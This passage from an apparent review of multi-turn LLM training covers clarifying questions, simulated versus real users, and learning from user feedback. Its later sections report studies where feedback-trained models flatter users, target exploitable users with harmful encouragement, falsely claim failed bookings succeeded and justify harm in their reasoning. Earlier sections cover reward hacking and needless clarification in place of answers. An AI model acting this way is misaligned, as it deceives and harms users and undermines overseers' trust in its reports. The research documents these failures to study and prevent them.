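The main side effect appears on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions, some of them ambiguous, about short texts. In one story, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents, and the question is "Where did they go when they left?" "When they left" could mean when the family left the zoo or when the grandparents left the child. Wu and colleagues tested the version of CollabLLM trained on coding and counted how often each model chose the right action, whether or not its answer was correct.

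| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification of ambiguous questions three times as often as the original model, but it also asked needlessly in 28% of clear cases, up from about 10%. Wu and colleagues emphasise average accuracy, on which CollabLLM leads with 62.6%, but that average gives ambiguous and clear questions equal weight. If one question in ten were ambiguous, CollabLLM would choose the right action 70% of the time and the original model 83%. CollabLLM does better only when at least a third of the questions are ambiguous.

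Over-asking is a natural result of how Wu and colleagues set up the training. They told the simulated user to begin with vague or incomplete requests, so there was nearly always something to ask about, and the interactivity rating also rewarded asking. Training on vague requests does not always lead to over-asking. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes an agent whose developers automatically rewrote precise requests as vague ones but also rewarded productivity and personalisation. The agent learned to ask only when necessary.

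Preference rewards can also lead a model to ask too many questions in one reply. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds new penalties during training as a model finds new ways to raise its score. The penalties added while training a model for multi-turn counselling included one for "excessive stacked follow-up questions". It applies when a reply asks two or more separate questions, which pressures the person to address several subjects at once.

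### How questions spread in Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model that developed the same habit. Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026, has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Reflection trained one teacher model for work such as programming and another for safety, accuracy and helpfulness, then distilled both into Beam.

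The second teacher was trained to use software tools for simulated users, for example in customer service. It had to ask the user follow-up questions in 59% of these tasks. The simulated user either followed a script or was a language model that gave details when asked. These conversations averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls. The reward was 1 if the result met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Reflection also checked that the simulated user could not reveal the expected answer.

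After this training, the model asked unnecessary questions in other kinds of conversation too. Reflection therefore added two graders to the reward for helpful conversation. One penalises unnecessary content, including needless follow-up questions. The other penalises withholding content, for instance by asking for clarification instead of answering. Reflection weighted each penalty by how often the grader's verdicts matched human labels, then multiplied the reward by the resulting factors. If a reply scores 0.8 for quality and the two factors are 0.9 and 0.5, its final reward is 0.36.

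Reflection reports that the penalties reduced both follow-up questions and clarifications, but it gives no figures and does not say whether useful questions also became rarer. That is a concern because the training for helpful conversation uses only the user's first message. A reward model compares Beam's reply with a fixed reply from another model, and the episode ends there. The graders must therefore decide whether a question was necessary without seeing the user's answer, as the raters did when they preferred an immediate letter to the landlord.

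Beam's developers used multi-turn reinforcement learning where a program or a list of criteria could check the final result, and single-turn RLHF for open-ended conversation. They also trained the model to remember instructions over several turns, but the reinforcement learning for this used stored conversations and adjusted only the last reply.

Reflection offers a formula for how quickly a habit spreads during training. Let $p$ be the share of replies that show the habit, and $g$ the number of standard deviations by which their rewards exceed those of other replies. The logarithm of the habit's odds, $L$, then changes at the rate

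$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\, g\, p(1-p),$$

where $c$ is a constant fitted on one training run. Questions spread if they earn more than direct answers, and a penalty that makes $g$ negative reverses this. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a habit found in half of all replies and about 0.01 for one found in a hundredth. A model that hardly ever asks therefore learns to ask about 25 times more slowly than one that asks half the time. A companion formula predicted the gains in reward across 318 training runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

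Other developers have disclosed less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super learned from 1.2 million rollouts in 21 environments, including multi-turn dialogue. The guide recommends this variety because agents trained in only one type of environment tend to overfit to its rewards. Beam's training was also varied, but its questions still spread. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a small conversational model that its developers post-trained with reinforcement learning alone. They tested its tool use in conversations where GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o played the users.

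### Weighing a question against its cost

Reflection penalised needless questions after they had become a problem. An assistant could instead estimate, before asking, whether the answer is worth the user's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard idea from decision theory. Let $b$ be the assistant's belief about what the user wants, and $V(b)$ the expected value of the best action under that belief. The value of a question $q$ is the expected improvement once the user has answered:

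$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid q, b)\, V(b_a) - V(b).$$

Here $a$ is a possible answer and $b_a$ is the belief after hearing it. The assistant subtracts a penalty from each question's expected gain, then asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive. In the tenant example, the answer raises the expected value from 0.84 to 1, a gain of 0.16. The penalty for asking is 0.10, which leaves a net gain of 0.06, so the assistant asks. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow a similar rule and ask when acting at once risks a large loss compared with acting on the answer.

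Unlike a fixed confidence threshold, this rule takes the stakes into account. Dong and colleagues gave a correct guess a value of 1 in a game about animals and 10 in a medical diagnosis. A question that raises the chance of being right by five percentage points is worth 0.05 in the game and 0.5 in the diagnosis. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the assistant should ask only in the diagnosis.

The method needs no training. A language model assigns probabilities to the possibilities, proposes a few questions with a limited set of answers, and predicts how each answer would change those probabilities. On guessing games, diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one. The researchers also chose the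 penalty for asking a question themselves, and a real user's patience is harder to measure.

Later work gives a more realistic account of the benefits and burdens of asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the assistant also considers that users may correct a wrong guess without being asked, which makes asking first less valuable. On household planning, this method met users' preferences 13 to 15% better than a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking only a fifth as many. This suggests that special training may be unnecessary, although the comparison included only one model trained to ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. A question about one task leaves less attention for the others, so the agent may do better to search for the information itself.

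Training can also reward questions for the information they obtain instead of for engagement. *When and What to Ask* (2026) records which missing points a model's questions covered and rewards individual turns accordingly. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) starts with a detailed description of a picture, removes between 1 and 15 details and lets the assistant ask one question per missing detail. The reward is the share of missing details that appear in the assistant's final description. Asking carries no penalty, but the number of questions is limited, so a trivial question takes the place of a better one.

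Qwen3-8B recovered 27.7% of the missing details from a simulated user before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it could not ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so training had improved its questions and not its guesses. The model always asked a set number of questions during training, and it did not learn when to stop. When it could choose how many to ask, it asked too few, the opposite of CollabLLM's problem, and recovered fewer details.

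In a preregistered study, 76 people each described six pictures and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. They answered 2.8 questions on average with the trained model and 4.9 with the original, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The trained model's pictures also moved closer to the target than the original's, but both gains in similarity were small (0.016 against 0.009, where 1 is a perfect match). The number of questions understates the effort, because both questions and answers were longer and the total dialogue grew from 195 words to 267. The assistant kept asking until the person stopped it, so the study tested the quality of its questions but not its judgement about when to ask.

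Here, training with a simulated user carried over to real people, but it does not always. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred an assistant trained with a language model playing the user over its untrained version only 51% of the time. The figure was 58% when the simulator had learned from real users' messages.

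## Simulated users and real users as sources of feedback

Every multi-turn method needs a source of user messages and a way to judge the result. Paid raters can read a whole transcript and check its facts, but they have to infer what the user wanted, and they can't know what the user would have written after a different reply. A simulated user can answer any reply as often as training requires, though perhaps not as a person would. Suh and colleagues varied only the program that played the user during training, and found that this determined whether people preferred the trained assistant. The logs of a deployed chatbot contain real users' answers, but only to the replies that chatbot gave.

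### Building a simulated user

The usual simulator is an ordinary assistant model with instructions to play a user. The instructions include the user's hidden goal $g$, such as getting a letter that demands a rent reduction. They may also include a persona or background $c$, for example an impatient person who expects short answers. The simulator reads these together with the conversation so far and writes the next message:

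$$u_{k+1} \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s_k, y_k, g, c).$$

In training, $p_{\text{sim}}$ replaces the real user's behaviour $p$, so the Q-values are for conversations with the simulator. If the simulated tenant always answers fully and politely, asking questions looks more valuable than it would be with a tenant who ignores half of them.

The alternative is to train a model on messages that real users wrote. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, did this with about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between ChatGPT and its users. Their model, UserLM, learned to predict each of the user's messages from the conversation so far and a summary of the user's goal. It also learned to predict when the user would leave. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and left out the details, because UserLM would have copied a detailed goal into its messages.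 Without any goal, nobody could have steered it towards a task. Training worked better when it started from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, than from a model already trained as an assistant.

### Too polite, too thorough, too patient

Training a model to be an assistant makes it worse at playing a user. In one test by Naous and colleagues, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it dropped that role and tried to answer its own question in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for the larger, 8-billion-parameter UserLM. The models prompted to play users also hardly ever recognised when a real user would have ended the conversation.

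In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, each playing the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant changes flight bookings or handles returns. GPT-5.2 was the assistant in every conversation. The table shows how often some features appeared in the customers' messages.

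| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to supply names, order numbers and dates at once, and seldom complained when the assistant made a mistake. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. A prompt that described these differences and told GPT-5-mini to act more like a person lowered its score on 50 tasks from 70.9 to 64.6, because some features of its behaviour became more human and others less so.

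The size of the gap also depends on the task and on who the real users are. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the assistant on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then chose 18 tasks whose success rates over five simulated runs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the average with simulated customers was 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%.

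That difference is small because larger ones in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the assistant succeeded with 39.0% of people, but on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8%. Chance explains part of the second result, since an assistant with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged across levels of difficulty, its success rate was off by 20.3 percentage points for them and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. An assistant trained with such a simulator may get little practice with the people it already serves worst.

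The people in both studies were paid to play customers with invented problems. They didn't risk losing a flight, so real customers may be even less patient.

A simulator that makes an assistant fail more often is not necessarily more realistic. When Naous and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with UserLM as the user, a GPT-4o assistant's score on mathematics and programming fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They call the lower score more realistic, but they did not have people do the same tasks. UserLM revealed about 76% of the task's details, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that were not in the task. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM scored 62.0, below most of the prompted simulators, and sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. The other three specialised simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2. These are small models trained on other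 kinds of conversation, and they had trouble following a detailed customer role.

### Testing an assistant with someone else

UserLM's low score seems to conflict with the success of the fine-tuned simulator that Suh and colleagues used. Their simulator also learned from WildChat, but it was larger, and the assistant's task was ordinary chat like that in WildChat. They trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as assistants with different simulators. Two language models that knew the hidden goal scored each conversation. The table gives those scores, out of 100, for new conversations with two of the simulators.

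| Simulator used in training | Tested with basic role-player | Tested with fine-tuned simulator | Preferred by people to untrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Role-player with varied personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The three trained assistants look equally good with the basic role-player and differ only with the more realistic user. In a similar comparison with another role-player, the differences grew as the conversation went on. Testing an assistant with the simulator used to train it can therefore hide a serious weakness. REFUEL and CollabLLM both used this kind of test, although CollabLLM's developers also recruited people as testers.

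But realistic messages do not make the scores realistic. The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained version even when it talked to the fine-tuned simulator, yet people had no preference between the trained and untrained versions. The human study covered only writing tasks, which may explain part of this discrepancy. Another likely reason is that the models that gave these scores also supplied the training rewards, so the assistant had learned to produce responses that they scored highly.

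Using a larger simulator improved the assistant when the simulator was fine-tuned, but not when it was a model role-playing a user. On WildBench, where models check replies to real users' requests against a list of requirements, an assistant trained with a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter simulator beat the untrained version 68.4% of the time, and one trained with a 32-billion-parameter simulator did so 75.0% of the time. Training with the fine-tuned simulator helped most in creative writing, role play and editing. It made no significant difference in mathematics or programming, where success depends less on working out what the user wants.

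The 283 participants talked to two assistants for at least five turns, chose the better of two replies at each turn, and continued from the one they chose. The 58% therefore reflects preferences between single replies in a long conversation, since no participant compared two finished conversations.

### DIAL: training a simulator to pass as real

A simulator that learns by imitation tends to repeat the most common messages and lose the rare ones. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) try to correct this with *DIAL* (direct iterative adversarial learning), which trains the simulator against a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell simulated conversations from real ones. They developed it with data from Ash, a mental-health support chatbot whose users had agreed to let their anonymised conversations be used for research.

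The simulator started as Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned on 160,000 sessions. It saw a profile of the user and summaries of their earlier sessions. In each round of DIAL, the simulator talks to chatbots, and a new discriminator learns from these conversations and real ones. After each of the user's messages, the discriminator estimates the probability $p_t$ that the user is real. The message's score is the change in the log-odds:

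$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

If the estimate drops from 0.6 to 0.3 after the simulated user thanks the chatbot at length, that message scores −1.25. A curt reply that raises the estimate to 0.7 instead would score 0.44. The program takes the two lowest-scoring messages, generates eight alternatives to each, and forms pairs in which one message has a positive score and the other a negative one. The simulator is then trained on these pairs with DPO. Zhu and colleagues chose DPO because a simulator that kept optimising against one discriminator would learn to exploit its errors. With DPO, the pairs stay fixed during a round, and the next round starts with a new discriminator.

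After three rounds, the simulator's vocabulary was more varied and its conversations were harder to tell from real ones. Team members who saw a real and a simulated session side by side picked the real one 55% of the time, down from 67% before DIAL (guessing would give 50%). With 100 pairs for each version, that drop could be due to chance. Longer simulated conversations were still easier to detect. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, the discriminator's score after one message fell from 0.24 to 0.06, and its score after ten messages fell from 0.80 to 0.34.

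A more practical test is whether a simulator exposes the same faults in a chatbot as real users do. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 look for faults in conversations with 14 versions of the chatbot. Across these versions, the correlation between fault rates with simulated and real users rose from 0.53 before DIAL to 0.82 after two rounds, then fell to 0.78 after the third. Llama-3.3-70B with only a prompt reached 0.63, so fine-tuning alone had not helped on this measure. With only 14 versions, the true correlation after two rounds could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.94. The mix of faults found with simulated users also became much more like the mix found with real users, and was closest after the third round.

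Zhu and colleagues used DIAL to test chatbots, not to train them. Suh and colleagues' results suggest that a more realistic simulator would also help in training, but in mental-health support a judge would still have to decide what counts as a good conversation.

### Learning from what users write next

A company with enough real conversations can use its users' replies to the chatbot as feedback. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified the user messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% repeated or refined an earlier request and included some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), turns such conversations into preference pairs.

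When a user asks for a correction, the model rewrites its earlier reply. If the tenant answers the letter with "mention that I reported it on 3 March", the rewritten letter includes the date and becomes the preferred reply, while the original becomes the rejected one. For requests without useful feedback, the model writes 64 replies and a reward model picks the best and the worst. In both cases, the model receives a persona, which is a summary of what the user tended to want in past conversations, such as statistics or short answers. The DPO loss includes the persona $c$ in the context, so training compares probabilities of the form $\pi(y \mid x, c)$.

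Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations from 1,268 users and had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0% with rewrites based on feedback, and to 51.3% with the reward model and personas. However, a version that rewrote its replies without seeing the feedback reached 46.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on what users had said. Ten people who compared replies preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 73 to 74% of the time.

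In multi-turn training, learning from corrections in this way can teach the chatbot to guess differently when it should learn to ask. Suppose the chatbot writes a repair letter and the tenant replies that they wanted a rent reduction. The rewritten reply is a rent-reduction letter, so the chatbot learns to answer the tenant's first message with one, even though that message did not mention rent. A persona helps only if the user's past conversations reveal the preference. RLHI also uses feedback to adjust only the reply immediately before it, unlike Iterative PPO.

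Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give a similar example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had Gemini-3-Flash decide whether each correction would apply to everyone who made the same request. It decided that 47.9% would, and a person who checked a sample agreed with most of its decisions.

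### How noisy the feedback is

A program has to find feedback in users' messages before a model can be trained on it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations by hand, then had GPT-4o-mini do the same. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Some users praised a model for giving in to a harmful request, so rewarding praise would weaken the model's safeguards.

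Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had criticised, then trained smaller models on the rewrites. Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 out of 10 on MT-Bench's short questions when the stronger model could see the criticism, and 6.38 when it could not. But on WildBench's longer requests, Vicuna-7B scored 23.4 when the stronger model could see the criticism and 28.0 when it could not, compared with 26.0 before this training. WildBench requests are usually detailed, and Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to infer unstated wishes made the model follow the requests less closely.

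To deal with the noise, Jin and colleagues dropped low-quality prompts and every rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. Feedback raised the win rate against ChatGPT by 23.4 points with these filters, but by only 2.5 points without them. The method learns from real users, but it relies on an existing reward model to select which of their corrections to use.

Dissatisfied users may also say nothing. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, had users report when they were dissatisfied, then tried to detect this from their messages. In English conversations, 17.8% of the labels were negative, so random guessing would give an average precision of 17.8%. The best detector reached at most about 33%. The messages contain some evidence of dissatisfaction, but training with a detector this weak would often reward replies that users disliked.

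Buttons for rating replies are clearer but rarely used. *Reading Between the Lines (2025)* reports that developers used them in 2% of conversations with a programming assistant, while 67% had a later message to analyse. These messages don't always express an opinion. *WildReward (2026)* counts a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction because it suggests that the user is engaged. The tenant who asks "and who do I send this to?" may be engaged, or may have received an incomplete answer.

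### TRACE: judging a conversation by its shape

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) introduces TRACE, a reward model based on signs of satisfaction that do not depend on what the user says about the chatbot. It converts every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, so a conversation becomes a path through the space of embeddings. TRACE measures how far the path moves from the user's goal, how abruptly it changes direction and how much the chatbot repeats itself. It also uses the timing of messages. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts the user's satisfaction from these measurements without using the text itself.

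The data came from about 2,100 conversations in which paid participants stated their goal and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. For each of 76 participants, Gooding and Grefenstette trained TRACE on the other participants' conversations and tested whether it could predict which of that participant's conversations had the higher rating. They compared it with a language model given the full transcript.

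| Reward model | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| TRACE, measurements only | 68.2% |
| Language model reading the transcript | 70.0% |
| Both combined | 80.2% |

The small difference between TRACE and the language model could easily be chance. Combining them helped so much because their predictions differed on 38.7% of pairs. TRACE did better on creative tasks, where users state their opinion less often, and the language model did better on accessibility support.

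The comparison somewhat favours TRACE, because it had learned from other participants' ratings while the language model had only a carefully written prompt. A text model trained on the same ratings might do better. TRACE also depends more on content than the word "shape" suggests, since its embeddings come from the text and some measurements need the user's stated goal, which a deployed chatbot would seldom have.

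Gooding and Grefenstette tested TRACE only on existing conversations and did not train an assistant with it. TRACE's measurements could mislead training because they describe what good conversations had in common, which may not be what made them good. Each additional turn was associated with a rating about 0.08 points lower, probably in part because conversations run longer when something goes wrong. A model rewarded for short conversations could learn not to ask the user questions.

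### When no person judges

People and models judge the same conversation differently. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants rated the conversations they had just had, and GPT-5.1 rated the same ones. On scales of three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant 1.11 points higher than the participants did for how human it seemed and 0.83 points higher for whether the customer would use it again. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

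Real users can misjudge whether a task succeeded. τ-bench checks automatically whether the assistant made the right changes to the database. Human participants thought the task had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that this check marked as failures. Some of these disagreements come from errors in the benchmark, and others from correct refusals that a strict check cannot recognise. But customers can't see the database, so they may leave satisfied, believing the assistant issued a refund when it didn't.

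In much of the research on multi-turn training, people do not judge at all, or do so only at the end.

| Method | Who played the user in training | Who judged in training | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTPO, Education Dialogue | Small model trained on Gemini's examples | Gemini Ultra | Gemini Ultra, Flan-T5 |
| REFUEL | Llama-3.1-70B | Reward model | GPT-4 |
| CollabLLM | GPT-4o-mini | Task measures and a language model | Task measures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 201 people |
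| Fine-tuned simulator, Suh and colleagues | Model trained on WildChat | Two language models | Other language models, 283 people |
| RLHI | Real users, from logs | Users' corrections and a reward model | o3, 10 people |

Human preferences still influence the feedback indirectly, because they shaped many of the models used as judges. But a developer who relies only on model judges cannot find out where those judges differ from users.

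Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured one such difference by having models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, Gemini-3-Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. For the cases where only the revision based on feedback had fixed the problem, they asked the stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro which revision was better. It chose the one that had fixed the problem in 34% of these cases, and otherwise preferred the revision that hadn't or called a tie. This figure is uncertain because, on real conversations, the program's judgments of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with people's.

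Their test with planted errors is more reliable, because the check agreed well with people there. Gemini-3.1-Pro chose the corrected reply in 54.6% of the cases where Gemini-3-Flash had needed feedback to fix the error. When Gemini-3-Flash judged a smaller model's revisions, it chose the corrected reply 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed the user's feedback. Errors that a model cannot find by itself are therefore also harder for it to judge, and these are the cases where a user's correction adds the most.

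## When a model changes the user who judges it

A conversation can change what the user believes and wants, and the user judges it only after those changes. Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant that the letter will get the heating fixed within days, although there is no guarantee of this. The tenant leaves reassured and rates the conversation highly before the landlord has opened the letter.

### Two routes to a high rating

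Write $o$ for what the conversation achieved and $\theta_T$ for the user's beliefs, wants and mood after the last turn. If the user supplies the conversation-level reward, then $R(\tau) = f(o, \theta_T)$, and the Q-value of a reply is

$$Q^{\pi}(s_k, y_k) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\big[f(o, \theta_T) \mid s_k, y_k\big].$$

A reply can raise this number by getting the user a better result or by changing how the user sees the result. The training algorithm receives only the total, so it reinforces both.

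Single-turn training rewards replies that please immediately, such as compliments. Multi-turn training also rewards replies that affect the user in ways that raise later ratings. Suppose that at turn one the chatbot can either ask calmly what the landlord has said so far or suggest that the landlord despises the tenant. Raters who see only this turn score the calm question 0.7 and the provocation 0.6. But the provocation angers the tenant, who by turn five is delighted with a harsh letter that makes a repair less likely and rates the conversation 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the calm conversation. With $\beta = 0.1$, training on the final ratings multiplies the odds of choosing the provocation over the question by about 2.7.

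These numbers follow the same pattern as those for the clarifying question, which also looked worse at first but led to a higher final score. The Q-values alone don't distinguish the helpful case from the harmful one.

The risk depends on who judges the conversation. A separate judge who reads the transcript has not become angry over five turns, but a false assurance can mislead that judge too. In the car sales and negotiation experiments, the reward depended directly on what the other party agreed to, so influencing that party was the whole task.

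### How a weak bias grows

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users when the facts or good judgement call for something else. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising a learned reward makes it worse. Take a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief, perhaps over several turns. Let $p$ be the share of the original model's replies that agree with it, and let $M_1$ and $M_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the replies that agree and the replies that don't. The best KL-penalised policy then changes the share by

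$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{p\,M_1 + (1-p)\,M_0}.$$

If every agreeing reply scores 0.2 more than every correction and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that agreed 30% of the time would then agree 76% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7%. A model that is sure of the facts therefore has some protection. But training can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average, because the exponential gives a few agreeing replies with extreme scores so much weight.

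Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. The resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would produce among all the policies that meet this condition. The penalty does not reduce sycophancy that the model already had.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly people prefer agreement in three collections of human comparisons. A language model graded each reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers compared replies, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users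 vote on replies to their own messages, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries. In all three, people often preferred agreement when the user was right.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not simply teach models to flatter. Their data weaken the flattery explanation, but with important exceptions. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the closest to feedback from a chatbot's own users.

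A weak preference can also have a large effect after optimisation. In the HH-RLHF pairs where one reply was more agreeable, that reply won 59% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a score difference of about 0.35, which at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of agreeing by about 35. This overstates the effect, because the calculation treats agreement as the only difference between the replies and counts agreement with users who were right.

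The problem remains when a model replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points, though the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Placing a matching user profile before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by seven points across 14 models. RLHI, which trains on users' corrections, supplies a similar profile.

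### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users reward harmful behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then used KTO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need preference pairs, to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

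| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

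Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded it and the others responded well to honest advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Paid annotators are harder to target this way, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply.

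Adding standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about failed bookings to another deception, asking users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behavior, and when 2% of users were exploitable, the scores matched those of the original model.

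When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This makes reading a model's reasoning a less reliable safeguard, although the written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply.

The experiment is now two years old, and its users were language models instructed to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. Their result for the 2% group weakens this objection, because the argument then requires only a few real users like these. The effect also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

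The experiment provides less evidence about longer conversations because its main settings lasted one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. They expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective. REFUEL, IterPO and similar methods are meant to improve long-horizon training, but their developers did not test for manipulation.

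### Ratings in deployed chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

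Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but its test scores were good and the users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. At the time, its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and since several changes were made at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Still, the case shows that a trial based on user approval can miss sycophancy, because sycophancy increases approval.

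In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help if users eventually noticed that they had received bad advice. But if the chatbot has changed what satisfies them, their later ratings have the same fault as short-term feedback.

Some developers train on users' behaviour instead of their ratings. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They labelled a reply as engaging if, for example, the user sent another message after it. They then trained a reward model to predict these labels. At each turn, the chatbot generated several replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

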